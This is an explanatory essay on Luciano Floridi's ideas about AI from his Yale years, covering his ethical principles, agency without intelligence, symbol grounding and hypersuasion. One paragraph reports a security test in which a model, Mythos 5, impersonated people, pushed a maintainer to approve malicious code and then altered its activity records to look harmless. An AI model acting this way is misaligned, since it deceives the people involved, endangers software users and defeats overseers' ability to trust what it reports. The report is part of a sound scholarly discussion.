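# Luciano Floridi's ideas on artificial intelligence in his Yale years

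## Floridi's move to Yale, his journal and his 2023 book on AI ethics

Luciano Floridi is an Italian philosopher who works on information, digital technology and the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). He founded the philosophy of information, which asks what information is and how it shapes knowledge and society, and since 2023 he has directed the Digital Ethics Center at Yale University. His main ideas on AI from these years are an ethical framework built on five principles, the thesis that AI is a form of agency without intelligence, the concept of "hypersuasion" (AI's power to shape what people believe and choose), and the argument that enthusiasm for AI has inflated a tech bubble. The ethical framework is the oldest of these, and much of it dates from his time at Oxford.

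### From Oxford to Yale

At Oxford, Floridi was professor of philosophy and ethics of information at the Oxford Internet Institute and ran its Digital Ethics Lab. He also held a chair in sociology at the University of Bologna, which he has kept. *Floridi to Lead New Digital Ethics Center at Yale*, a notice from January 2023, reported that he had accepted Yale's offer, and Exeter College's *Professor Luciano Floridi to lead Digital Ethics Center at Yale University* (2023) gave that autumn as his starting date. He joined Yale as the center's founding director and a professor in the Cognitive Science Program. He is now the John K. Castle Professor in the Practice of Cognitive Science.

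Two of the texts that people associate with Floridi's Yale years came out before he arrived there. The editorial that launched the agency thesis appeared online on 10 March 2023 and lists his affiliations as Oxford and Bologna. Oxford University Press published his *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* on 11 August 2023. His Yale publications mostly extend these two works from his time at Oxford.

The center studies the governance of digital technology and its ethical, legal and social implications. It started with a research team of five, three international fellows and two undergraduate assistants, according to the Yale Daily News article *Yale establishes new Digital Ethics Center under Italian philosopher*. Early projects covered chips for neural interfaces and national control of digital infrastructure. Floridi told the paper that he sometimes describes himself as "the town's dentist",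 who tells people to floss before it is too late. Some of this preventive work concerns legislation. In 2025 the center held a summit for lawmakers from US states, which had more than 700 AI bills in the previous year and no federal framework to follow. Floridi had done similar work in Europe as a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. In ISSNAF's 2026 interview *Luciano Floridi*, he said the group's guidelines became the ethical frame of the EU's AI Act.

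### The journal and its editorials

Floridi has edited *Philosophy & Technology*, a Springer journal, since it began under that name. He published a notice, *Philosophy & technology* (2010), in the gazette The Reasoner in July 2010 and was writing in the journal by 2011. He appears to still be editor in chief, since both the journal's page reporting its 2025 downloads and the *Press* page of his own website list him in that post. The journal takes philosophical work on technology from any tradition and sends research articles to double-blind review, in which neither author nor referee knows the other's name. Its rules bar the editor in chief from publishing original research there, so Floridi writes editorials and commentaries. He has used them to introduce ideas including the "cleaving power" of the digital in 2017, a distinction between two kinds of rules in 2019, digital sovereignty in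 2020, and agency without intelligence in 2023. The first two later became parts of the 2023 book.

Floridi's *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) shows how quickly the format allows a text to be published. The journal received it on 1 March and accepted it the same day. It was online a hundred days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. For an ordinary submission, peer review alone would have taken about three months. Some of the references have an access date of 6 March, so Floridi was evidently still working on the text after the journal accepted it.

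The editorial was published quickly, but with less scrutiny than peer review would have given it. Floridi thanks seven colleagues for comments, but he chose them, and no anonymous referee could delay publication. He asserts that large language models (systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce and process language) do not think, reason or understand, and offers little argument beyond a few references and examples. One example is a riddle about "Laura's mother's only daughter" that ChatGPT got wrong, and Floridi concedes in the same sentence that the answer may already have changed. A referee would probably have asked him to define intelligence first. The editorial is best read as a proposal, and it would be inaccurate to cite it as a peer-reviewed result.

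The journal publishes other views. The editorial cites a paper by Konstantine Arkoudas, then forthcoming in *Philosophy & Technology*, whose title denies that ChatGPT is a "stochastic parrot". Critics of Floridi's ideas have also published in the journal.

### The infosphere and the digital's cleaving power

Floridi's ethics builds on a picture of the world that he has developed for more than two decades. He calls the whole environment of information, digital and analogue, the infosphere. In Fontevecchia's interview *Luciano Floridi* (2026), he repeated his claim that the internet was a new place to live from the start, not just a new medium of communication like radio. Someone who walks down a street following directions on a phone, while the phone sends their position to a map that other people are using, is neither online nor offline. Floridi calls this condition "onlife".

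Digital technology changes this environment through what he calls its cleaving power. "To cleave" can mean both to split and to stick together, and Floridi intends both senses. Digital technology couples things that used to be separate, such as a person's identity and their personal data. In a bank's computer system, for example, the customer is the record. It also decouples things that used to go together, such as presence and location when a surgeon advises on an operation by video. And it can recouple things that had separated over time, such as consumer and producer when the people who watch videos on a platform also make them. AI is another decoupling, this time of successful action from intelligence.

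The examples are easy to accept, but Floridi uses them to support a stronger philosophical claim, that the digital has changed the nature of these things and not only the way people handle them. In a symposium on the book in the online forum Syndicate, Alessandro Blasimme argued that if this transformation has already happened and nobody can reverse it, ethics seems left with adapting to it piece by piece. Floridi answered that the world crossed the threshold around the time of Alan Turing, but that the consequences have only begun to unfold and better design can still steer them, a claim on which his ethics depends.

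### The book and its five principles

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* has 13 chapters in two parts. In Part One (chapters 1 to 3), Floridi interprets AI's past, present and foreseeable future. He argues that AI is agency without intelligence and that it succeeds where people have "enveloped" it by reshaping the surroundings to suit the machine. Part Two is about the ethical consequences. It covers principles, ways of evading them and their relation to law (4 to 6); criminal uses, good practice and the problems of algorithms (7 to 9); and AI for social good, climate change and the United Nations' development goals (10 to 12). In the last chapter, Floridi proposes an alliance between environmental and digital policy.

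Many ethical principles for AI already existed when Floridi wrote. Nataša Daničić's 2025 review of *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* mentions more than 160 documents with ethical guidelines for AI. Floridi compared prominent lists from Europe and North America and found that five principles covered their main concerns, four of which were the standard principles of bioethics. He thinks these four fit AI because bioethics also deals with new kinds of agents, patients and environments. He and twelve co-authors first published the framework in 2018 for the European project AI4People.

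Beneficence requires that AI serve the common good of humanity and its natural surroundings. Nonmaleficence separately requires that it do no harm, since a system can do much good overall and still injure some people. Under the principle of autonomy, people may delegate decisions to a machine, but they should choose which ones and should always be able to take them back. Justice requires that the benefits reach everyone. The fifth principle, explicability, has no counterpart among the four from medicine. Floridi added it because AI systems are often opaque even to the people who run them. It covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. Without knowing these, nobody could check whether the system meets the other four principles.

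The principles in any such list can conflict, a problem Tatiana Lozano Ortega raises in a 2025 review of *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Floridi adopts the method of current bioethics, which works from cases and does not derive its principles from a single moral theory, so it is unclear how to settle a case in which two principles conflict. Lozano Ortega finds such cases in the book. For example, Floridi endorses nonmaleficence but assumes that a ban on autonomous weapons is not feasible. Bioethicists have heard the same complaint about their four principles for decades, and they usually reply that people must use judgement to weigh them. That may be right, but then the framework only identifies what people should consider, and they still have to make the decision themselves.

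Organisations can also use principles to avoid ethical work. Floridi describes five ways of doing so:

- Ethics shopping is picking, from the many lists on offer, the principles that fit what the organisation already does.
- Ethics bluewashing, the digital cousin of greenwashing, is advertising superficial measures in order to look better than one is.
- Ethics lobbying holds up self-regulation as a reason to delay or weaken a law, or its enforcement.
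- Ethics dumping moves questionable work to countries with lax rules and brings the results back to countries with strict ones.
- Ethics shirking is doing less ethical work wherever the return on it looks small.

A single shared list partly remedies ethics shopping, since it leaves less to choose from, but it does nothing about the other four risks. Daničić finds the synthesis useful but thinks it remains to some extent a declaration, leaving open how to put it into practice.

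### Hard ethics, soft ethics and a hospital

Floridi's own answer to the question of practice is to distinguish hard ethics from soft ethics. Hard ethics is what people usually mean when they discuss values, rights and duties, and it helps to make and repeal laws. The moral case against apartheid legislation is an example. Soft ethics applies once a decent law is in place. It concerns what an organisation ought to do "over and above the existing regulation", without trying to change the law or get round it. Floridi calls it post-compliance ethics. He compares the difference to that between playing by the rules and playing well enough to win.

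A hospital might buy a system that predicts which of its patients will soon need emergency care, so that nurses can call them first. Such tools are common, and the Yale center publicised a systematic review of them in 2025. If the regulator has approved the software, the data contract meets privacy law and the lawyers see no discrimination, the purchase is lawful in every respect and a compliance officer has nothing more to check.

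Under the five principles, the hospital has more to do. For beneficence, it would check whether the calls keep anyone out of the emergency ward, which accurate predictions alone don't guarantee. For nonmaleficence, it would look at the patients whom the system wrongly marks as safe. Autonomy means that a nurse can overrule the ranking without having to justify herself to a manager, and that patients know a machine helped to rank them, even if no law obliges the hospital to tell them. Justice is harder to satisfy because a system that learned from past hospital visits will underestimate the risk to people who were ill but stayed away because they lived far off or could not take time off work. Soft ethics requires a check for this, though the law may not. Explicability means that a doctor can give the patient a reason and that a named person answers for mistakes. Floridi's 2024 introduction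 *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the American Philosophical Quarterly, adds that a healthcare system should have confidentiality, informed consent and nonmaleficence built into every layer, from data collection to the recommendation.

Lozano Ortega's objection applies again when the hospital has to choose between a more accurate product and one that is easier to explain. The framework identifies the conflict between beneficence and explicability, but it doesn't specify how many missed emergencies are acceptable in exchange for an explanation.

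Floridi's distinction also leaves out guidance that falls between legislation and a hospital's own ethical judgement. Health authorities issue guidelines, opinions and recommendations that carry no penalties but are risky for hospitals to ignore. Lawyers call this soft law. The legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo objected in the Syndicate symposium that Floridi loosely models soft ethics on soft law and then overlooks it. Soft law matters to Pagallo because it helps settle what the rules are and because it allows for degrees of compliance. A hospital can comply fully, tolerably or barely, and classing it only as compliant or non-compliant would hide the difference. Pagallo wanted to know how soft ethics and soft law interact.

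Floridi replied warmly to Pagallo but did not quite answer his question. He agreed that the two complement each other, citing Aristotle, Hart and Dworkin in support, and called for better measures of how well soft law works. He also described hard ethics as a search for "immutable principles and moral absolutes" and soft ethics as the flexible part. The book instead distinguishes them by their relation to the law, so a post-compliance duty can be strict and a law-making principle can be open to revision. The book's distinction is better, but Pagallo's question about it remains unanswered.

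Alexander Kriebitz and Christoph Lütge approached the same distinction through fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. They see two traditions in the EU's AI Act. The list of AI features that cause trouble, opacity among them, comes from ethics, and the account of what counts as harm in a given setting comes from fundamental rights. Kriebitz and Lütge object to classing rights as hard ethics and limiting ethics to whatever remains after compliance, for two reasons. First, rights legally bind states but not, in themselves, companies. A public hospital must therefore respect them directly, while the firm that sold it the software has no such direct legal duty, and how much one can ask of the firm depends on its influence over the outcome. Second, ethics is needed before any question of compliance arises, because someone has to notice that a system trained on past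 visits could be unfair.

Floridi agreed. He wrote that ethics as a whole matters throughout the life of a regulation, and that the split into hard and soft becomes useful only once laws are in place. This concession is sensible, but it narrows the idea, because soft ethics then has little to offer in countries that have no AI law yet or have a bad one. Floridi also argued that soft ethics can adapt faster than legislation, because companies can revise their practices without going through a parliament. That is true, but the same freedom lets them lower their standards, which is how bluewashing and shirking work. Daničić counts soft ethics among the book's more original ideas but finds it more a programme than a practical method. The symposium gives no reason to disagree with her, and it was sympathetic to Floridi. Pagallo and Lütge were both among his co-authors on the 2018 framework.

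### Underuse, the recommendations, and Green and Blue

Most writing on AI ethics deals with misuse and overuse. Floridi argues that a society can also do harm by using AI too little, out of "fear, ignorance, misplaced concerns, or excessive reaction". For example, a hospital harms patients if its board rejects a prediction system for fear of a lawsuit and the system would have caught emergencies that the nurses missed. Underuse is easy to overlook because those patients never learn that the system would have helped them.

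Pagallo thinks this is one of the book's main merits and tries to estimate the cost of underuse. For Italy, which spends about 9% of its gross domestic product on public health, he puts the cost of underused technology at 1% to 2% of the whole economy. That would be about 11% to 22% of the health budget, an enormous share. His American figure, opportunity costs of around 15% in outpatient care, comes from research that priced the time patients spend getting care, and AI might save only some of that time. The argument for taking underuse seriously does not depend on these numbers, but without sound ones nobody can tell whether a given hesitation is underuse or prudence, and vendors have reason to call it underuse.

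Floridi offers 20 recommendations for avoiding both kinds of error, which he also developed from the 2018 framework. He groups them under the verbs assess, develop, incentivise and support. They include auditing mechanisms that look for unwanted consequences of AI systems, agreed measures of trustworthiness, incentives for socially preferable and environmentally friendly technology, and school curricula on AI's legal and ethical impact. Most are for governments or professional bodies to carry out, so a single hospital could do little with them. Daničić notes that the recommendations would require a high degree of political will and international cooperation.

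Floridi's hopes for AI are largest on climate, where the conflict between his principles is also plainest. AI can help to model the climate and save energy, but it also consumes a great deal of energy. In his 2024 introduction, he lists its use of water, rare earth minerals, and electricity for computing and cooling, as well as emissions that rise with the number of devices. He proposes more efficient machines, renewable power, recycling, and using AI itself to pursue the United Nations' goals. He describes this programme as a marriage of the Green (all our habitats, natural and artificial) and the Blue (digital technology), and calls it the human project for the twenty-first century.

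The success of the marriage depends on whether AI saves more than it uses, which no ethical principle can settle in advance. Lozano Ortega calls the book the most exhaustive recent work on its subject and an excellent starting point, but thinks Floridi overstates what AI can do for complex problems relative to the risks. Lozano Ortega also thinks some of the risks and opportunities in the book may contradict each other, and gives the example of its call for more AI and its warnings about AI's footprint. Floridi has been working on a sequel on politics, *The Politics of Information*, and Pagallo hopes it will develop soft ethics further. The latest book Floridi discussed in the 2026 ISSNAF interview, *La differenza fondamentale*, returns to the subject of Part One and the claim that AI acts without understanding.

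## AI as agency without intelligence

Floridi had a theory of artificial agents long before ChatGPT. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), he and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders proposed three criteria for being an agent. Interactivity means the agent and its environment can act on each other. Autonomy means the agent can change its own state without anything outside prompting it. Adaptability means its interactions can change the rules it follows. A chess program that answers its opponent's moves is interactive. If it keeps calculating while the opponent thinks, it is also autonomous, and if losing changes how it plays, it is adaptable. It needs no beliefs, desires or consciousness to meet these criteria.

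Many philosophers require more for agency than Floridi does. On the standard view, an agent acts because of mental states such as beliefs and desires, as Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. Floridi holds the non-standard view, on which agency comes in degrees, beginning with interactivity and growing with autonomy and adaptability.

### The argument in steps

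Floridi's 2023 editorial applied this idea to large language models. He did not lay out the argument formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Anything that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable is an agent, whether or not it has a mind.
2. Large language models work statistically on the form of texts and not on their meaning.
3. They still often produce texts that nobody could tell from a person's.
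4. They improve with feedback. A sea wave also makes a difference to the world, but it cannot learn to make a better one.
5. So they are agents, and successful ones.
6. Intelligence requires understanding, and a system that works only on form understands nothing.
7. So people have built agents that act successfully without being intelligent.

Floridi calls this *agere sine intelligere*, Latin for "acting without understanding". The argument depends mostly on steps 2 and 6, but step 4 is also open to question. Here Floridi relied on reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards. OpenAI had used it to turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT. He called the result a form of agency "never seen before". This is overstated, because AlphaZero, the DeepMind program he uses as an example in his book, had learned chess by reinforcement in 2017.

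The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023) raised a different problem in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, within days of the editorial's publication. He pointed out that ChatGPT does not improve by itself, because firms with billions of dollars at stake constantly monitor and direct it. On this view, the learner is the company together with its product. Carrigan was right about the system Floridi was describing, but his objection has since lost some force because present-day agents also adjust to what they encounter during a task, without engineers retraining them.

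### How agency succeeds without intelligence

Floridi explains that a system that understands nothing can do so well because people have rearranged the world around it. A robot washing dishes at a sink would have to see well and handle them delicately, but a dishwasher does neither, because its designers built a closed box in which racks hold the plates and jets of water reach them. In his book, Floridi calls this rearrangement "enveloping", after the roboticists' term "envelope" for the space within which a robot works.

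Enveloping works by turning difficult tasks into complex ones. A task's complexity is how many steps and how much computing it takes, and its difficulty is how much skill it takes. Tying a shoelace is simple but difficult because it has few steps but needs nimble fingers. Machines can handle enormous complexity but have trouble with difficulty. The dishwasher's programme is more complicated than a person's routine with a sponge, but it needs no dexterity. Floridi had listed this conversion of difficulty into complexity among AI's likely developments in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, which he published in 2019 and posted again in 2020. In the book he accepts that it may make a task vastly more complex, but he thinks it is worthwhile as long as the task becomes less difficult.

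The best envelope for a computer is a game like chess. Its rules are constitutive, meaning that they generate every legal move, and moves such as castling did not exist before them. In the Syndicate symposium on the book, the philosopher Massimo Durante noted that players missing a knight can use a cork instead, since the rules make the piece what it is. Football has constraining rules, which only limit how people may kick a ball, something they could do before the rules existed.

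A computer can play chess against itself, determine who won and learn from games that no human ever played. Floridi infers that if people can turn a process into a game, and the game into one with constitutive rules, AI will be able to generate all its own training data and "be the best 'player' on this planet", as AlphaZero was at chess. He expects that AI for health and economics will still require at least some records of real events, because the rules in those fields only constrain what happens.

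This account explains dishwashers and chess programs better than it explains language models. Conversation is more like football than chess, and nobody adapted English to suit ChatGPT. Floridi could answer that people unintentionally built the envelope by putting their texts online for decades. That is fair, but if the envelope includes most of what people have written, it does little to explain why a machine succeeds at one task and fails at another.

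### A world reshaped for machines

If AI does best in surroundings built for it, its owners have a reason to keep rebuilding those surroundings. Durante asked what this does to politics. Modern states ruled territories with borders, but some power now consists in control over digital protocols and interfaces. Durante expects a further kind of political space, structured enough for a computer to simulate and predict what people in it will do, and he asked what "game" politics will play there.

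An online form for a welfare benefit illustrates the worry. A law that forbids false claims is a constraining rule, which people can break, contest in court or disobey on principle. The form is closer to a constitutive rule, because an applicant whose circumstances match none of its options has no way to proceed, legally or illegally.

Floridi accepted Durante's analysis and added that citizens may live under constitutive rules that they cannot see and never agreed to, and that a system that creates and enforces a rule at the same time weakens the separation of powers. He also thinks that AI could make complicated political questions easier for the public to follow and help find points of agreement. In his view, the outcome depends on how AI systems are designed, and he calls their design a political project. He did not answer the hard part of Durante's question, which is who could make companies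 that answer only to their markets design AI for democracy.

Alessandro Blasimme took up a question Floridi asks in the book: whether people are the purpose of enveloping or part of its material. Warehouse workers who walk the routes a machine sets for them look more like material. Floridi agreed that Kant's distinction between ends and means is the right one here. He also compared enveloping, which physically changes the world, with what Martin Heidegger called enframing, the habit of seeing the whole world as a stock of resources. The contrast is useful because people can give up a way of thinking and still live in buildings, cities and offices that suit machines, but it does not provide a test for when enveloping has started to use people as means.

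### Artificial agency as a kind of its own

In 2025 Floridi published a longer article that bases the thesis on the multiple realisability of agency. A property is multiply realisable when very different things can have it, as both a pendulum and a quartz crystal can keep time. If agency is like this, it does not require a brain or an inner life. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, summarises the resulting classification, which distinguishes artificial agency from the purposefulness of living things, the determinism of ordinary machines and the intentions of human beings. Floridi calls its collective form "artificial social agency". Campedelli, a criminologist, adopts the idea because AI agents that interact with one another may do unlawful things that no person planned. Criminologists can study such acts without first deciding whether the agents have minds.

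*La differenza fondamentale* (2025) places the thesis in a larger argument. In the Spanish edition, *Esto no es inteligencia* (2026), Floridi traces talk of machine intelligence to two habits that reinforce each other: people describe machines as if they were minds, and some cognitive scientists describe minds as if they were computers. He then analyses agency in detail and ends the first half of the book with a conjecture that generative AI is inherently fallible. He predicts that "AI" will become a term like "HP" (horsepower), which nobody takes literally. In his view, the new interpretation does not make AI less important, because agency without intelligence is as great a "miracle" as artificial minds would have been, though with different consequences.

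### Are these systems agents at all?

Much of the opposition comes from philosophers who think Floridi attributes too much to AI. Wong (2025) complains that writers on artificial agents, Floridi among them, assume that such systems can act and never ask how that is possible. This is true of the 2023 editorial, which spends a few sentences on the matter, but less fair to Floridi's work as a whole, since he had given criteria for agency in 2004.

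*From AI to Octopi and Back*, a chapter for a forthcoming volume on the philosophy of AI, challenges Floridi's criteria for agency. It argues that an octopus's tentacle is interactive, autonomous and adaptable but is not an agent, because its behaviour makes no sense in isolation. If that is right, the three criteria are not sufficient, and AI systems may be more like tentacles than like octopuses. Floridi could reply with his method of "levels of abstraction", which requires investigators to state which features of a thing they are observing. They could then call the tentacle an agent when observing it alone, without having to do so when observing the whole animal. This reply works, but if agency depends on the chosen level, it is harder to maintain that AI is a new kind of agent in its own right, rather than something people find it useful to describe as one.

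Enactivists, who ground agency in the organisation of living bodies, set stricter conditions. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, have norms that come from its own need to keep existing, and actively regulate its interactions with the world. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply these conditions in *Transforming Agency* and conclude that language models are not agents. Floridi has cited their work to support his view that models cannot give symbols meaning, but he still calls the models "a new kind of stochastic agents". His position is compatible with theirs only if he rejects the enactivist definition of an agent.

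Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a model which picks its next word partly at random has not made a choice, and that moral responsibility requires an agent that stands behind what it does. Floridi can accept nearly all of this, because he places responsibility for a model's output entirely with the people who design, run and use it. He and Keshet disagree mostly about whether something that cannot be responsible should still be called an agent.

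In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes each system by a profile rather than a yes-or-no answer: how goal-directed and autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how well it plans over long periods, and whether it acts for reasons. This is more informative than Floridi's three criteria, but it also makes agency harder to separate from intelligence, because long-term planning is a form of agency that most people would also call a sign of intelligence. Fourie recounts a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute of an unreleased Anthropic model, Mythos 5. The model looked up the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several identities, tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. In 2023 Floridi could point to a chatbot that wrote fluently but reasoned badly.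 It is much harder to describe what Mythos 5 did as agency without including anything that looks like thought.

### Form, meaning and experience

Other critics accept that AI systems are agents but think they are also intelligent. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in the magazine Noema that today's leading language models are already the first examples of artificial general intelligence. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, presents their view alongside Floridi's and gives their reasons: the models cover many topics and tasks in many languages, handle images and sound, and can learn. List thinks there are good reasons to treat many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, because nobody can explain their behavior well from their low-level algorithms alone.

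Floridi does not think such performance bears on the matter. In a 2025 interview with Public Seminar, he defended the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man in a closed room answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing a word of the language. In Floridi's own version, a person and a machine assemble a million-piece jigsaw on opposite sides of a transparent screen. The person sees a Raphael fresco emerge and assumes the machine sees it too. But on the machine's side every piece is white, and the machine is only matching shapes.

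His most careful defence of this claim is technical. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the mappings between them, to compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world. Let h stand for a person's situation, including what she knows and wants to find out. On the human route she consults reliable texts and interprets them, which gives her a set of propositions, P_human(h). On the machine route she writes a prompt, the model returns a string of symbols, and she interprets the string, which gives her another set, P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound when

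P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, when it contains nothing that an ideal reader could not have got from the texts. Anything extra is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. When a customer-service chatbot at the payments company Klarna answered a request for Python code, it failed by this standard although the code was correct, because nothing in the company's service material supported it.

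The human side has one more mapping, directly from the person's situation to the world, which represents experience. Someone who writes that snow is white has usually seen snow, whereas a model has learned only that people write it. Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models do not solve the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols come to be about things. The models avoid it by using texts written by people who had already solved it, and users supply the meaning again when they read the output.

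The three authors anticipate several objections. Some researchers hold that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, which models capture very well. The authors reply that in people these relations rest on bodily experience and on the practice of giving reasons. They argue that images do not help, because a photograph is another representation made by people, and that search tools do not help either, because their results are only more content. They also count the sensor data that robots process as representation, not experience.

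The reply about robots is the weakest. A retina also converts light into signals, so Floridi and colleagues need to explain why a camera's signals are mere representations while the eye's put a person in touch with the world. They grant that philosophers disagree about whether a sufficiently rich connection between sensing and acting could one day ground symbols. They also say that their diagram formally shows the gap, since the model's route has no mapping for experience. But they drew the diagram to express their view, so it makes the claim more precise without giving any new reason to believe it.

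### The mathematics of 2026

Floridi supported the claims in his 2023 editorial with errors that models made on the riddle about Laura's mother and on simple arithmetic, including the numbers in a crochet pattern. He compared the models to lazy students who assemble an essay from the set reading and add nothing to it.

That evidence is now only of historical interest. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis that djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more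 than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Whatever produced these results, they went beyond the material the systems were trained on.

They do not refute the thesis as Floridi now states it. He told Public Seminar that a visitor who finds clean dishes in his kitchen cannot tell whether he or the machine washed them, because identical results can come from different processes. The same is true of a theorem. But by the same principle, failure is no evidence that a system lacks understanding, so Floridi should not have offered Laura's mother as an illustration of a system "understanding nothing" of its texts.

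The results also closely fit his account of where AI succeeds. Formal proof has constitutive rules, since the rules of logic determine what counts as a step. A computer can check each step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, much as a chess program checks moves. OpenAI's November 2026 result on the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, has a proof in Lean, according to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026). Anyone who accepted Floridi's 2023 condition would have expected AI to succeed early in mathematics. The use of Lean also fits his conjecture that generative AI is always fallible, because the checker catches the model's mistakes.

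The rules determine which steps are legal, but not which of the countless legal steps are useful. Mathematicians call the ability to find the useful steps insight, and have usually taken it as a mark of understanding. Floridi has to hold that search and pattern matching can find them too. Most people now accept this for chess, and he may be right about mathematics as well, but there the claim is much bigger.

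Mathematics is also a difficult case for the grounding argument. Nobody has seen or touched an infinite set, so a model's lack of contact with the physical world matters less here than it does with snow. The definition of soundness also depends here on how capable the ideal reader is. If she can derive everything that follows from existing texts, her set contains most theorems that anyone will ever prove, and the definition is nearly empty. But if she is only careful and well read, a correct proof that nobody had thought of counts as a hallucination, as Klarna's Python code does.

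So no performance could count against the thesis, as Floridi more or less says. That need not be a fault in a claim about inner processes, provided that evidence about those processes could count against it. Floridi and his co-authors discuss such evidence from Wu and colleagues (2025), who found components inside models that carry information from a scene to the matching word. When Wu and colleagues disabled some of these components, the models did worse. Floridi and his co-authors answer that the scene, too, reaches the model only as a representation. With both behaviour and mechanism set aside, the thesis amounts to the claim that AI has no experience of the world. This is plausible, but narrower than the claim that AI has no intelligence.

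Striano observes in *Can artificial agents act?* that whether solving problems without understanding them is intelligence probably depends on how one defines intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig define it by the range of things a system can do, and by that definition the mathematics of 2026 counts heavily against Floridi, though it is irrelevant if intelligence requires experience. Floridi told Public Seminar that he had once counted more than twenty definitions, and he did not commit to any of them.

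The thesis is therefore no guide to what AI will be unable to do. The editorial said that language models "are not a step towards any sci-fi AI", but nothing in the seven steps supports that forecast. An agent without experience or intentions can still prove theorems and try to trick a software maintainer, and it may be able to change people's minds.

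## Hypersuasion: how AI may shape what people believe and choose

Floridi set out the idea of hypersuasion in *Hypersuasion*, a May 2024 editorial in his journal. Hypersuasion works through personalised influence at scale. He returned to the idea that October in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, his introduction for the American Philosophical Quarterly. There he defines it as "the hyper-persuasion that AI can exercise on each of us" and counts it among the problems AI has created, rather than old ones it has made worse.

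The definition covers more than chatbots. Floridi's example is the recommender system, which selects the videos, news or products that a person sees next. Such a system can influence people through what it leaves out, without arguing for anything. Floridi thinks this influence extends from choosing a film to choosing a school, a job or a party to vote for. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), which Floridi cites, adds that systems may persuade people even if nobody designed them to.

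### From personal data to a changed mind

Suppose a town is about to vote on a new bypass, and the builder uses AI to campaign for it. Floridi points out that AI can combine previously separate records into a detailed profile, which might show that one resident drives to work and has a child with asthma. The system predicts from this profile that she will care more about clean air than about a shorter commute, so a language model writes her a message about traffic fumes outside the school. She sees versions of it for weeks, at almost no cost to the builder, and may eventually vote for the bypass.

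The weakest step in the chain is from predicting what someone will do to changing it. A recommender system that always suggests the film a person would have picked anyway predicts perfectly but has no influence, so accurate profiling is not enough to show hypersuasion. Floridi also counts "filter bubbles", in which people mostly see what they already agree with, as hypersuasion. These keep beliefs in place, while the bypass campaign tries to change one. Including both makes the concept hard to test, because it fits a changed mind and an unchanged one equally well.

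Advertisers and propagandists have long studied their audiences, but Floridi claims that AI can personalise influence more deeply and reach more people. A broadcaster sends one message to millions, and a good salesperson adapts to one customer at a time, but an AI system can adapt to millions of people at once. It is also cheap and runs constantly, and people spend more and more of their lives in the infosphere, where it can reach them. The difference is therefore mostly one of degree, and experiments can at least partly measure it.

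### Why Floridi thinks persuasive technology is not neutral

The same techniques could persuade people to stop smoking or to distrust a safe vaccine. Floridi uses his double-charge thesis, which he had argued for in 2023, to reject the view that the technology is neutral and only its users deserve praise or blame. The thesis holds that a technology is always pulled towards both good and evil uses, though one pull may be stronger. For example, a bayonet and a bread knife can each slice bread or kill, but their designers gave them different tendencies. If Floridi is right, the people who design a persuasive system share responsibility for whether it tends towards good or evil uses.

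The double-charge thesis fits awkwardly with Floridi's principle of autonomy. He allows that some loss of autonomy may benefit the people persuaded, their society or the environment. The results of a hypersuasive vaccination campaign might then justify it. But people disagree about which results are good, and the thesis offers no way to settle the disagreement.

### How something without intentions can persuade

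Persuasion is usually intentional. A commentator whose fans copy her opinions as soon as they hear of them has influenced the fans without persuading them. This makes it hard to explain how AI could persuade anyone if, as Floridi believes, it acts without intending anything. McKenna's *Sophistry on Steroids* (AI & Society, 2025) adopts Floridi's solution, which is to treat AI as a technology of persuasion, like radio or television. On this view, the builder intends to win votes for the bypass and uses the model to do so. He need not know what the model tells each resident, as long as he intends it to give them reasons.

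*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) supports the idea that persuasion doesn't require understanding, because the language models in its experiments debated persuasively but could not show that they grasped the structure of the debate. Floridi's solution works less well for recommender systems. If a video platform's owners only want people to keep watching, and viewers' politics shift as a side effect, nobody intended the shift. The shift would count as hypersuasion under Floridi's definition, but not as persuasion in the ordinary sense.

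### McKenna's objection

McKenna considers Floridi's position alarmist and unsupported by the evidence. The objection begins with experiments in which AI was about as persuasive as people. In one experiment with 4,829 participants, later published in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), messages from language models shifted views on policies such as a carbon tax, but McKenna notes that messages written by people did about as well. People are not especially persuasive, since political campaigns usually have small effects or none.

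McKenna then argues that better models may not change this. Following the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, McKenna holds that people evolved to watch for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart, so there may be a limit to how far anyone can persuade them.

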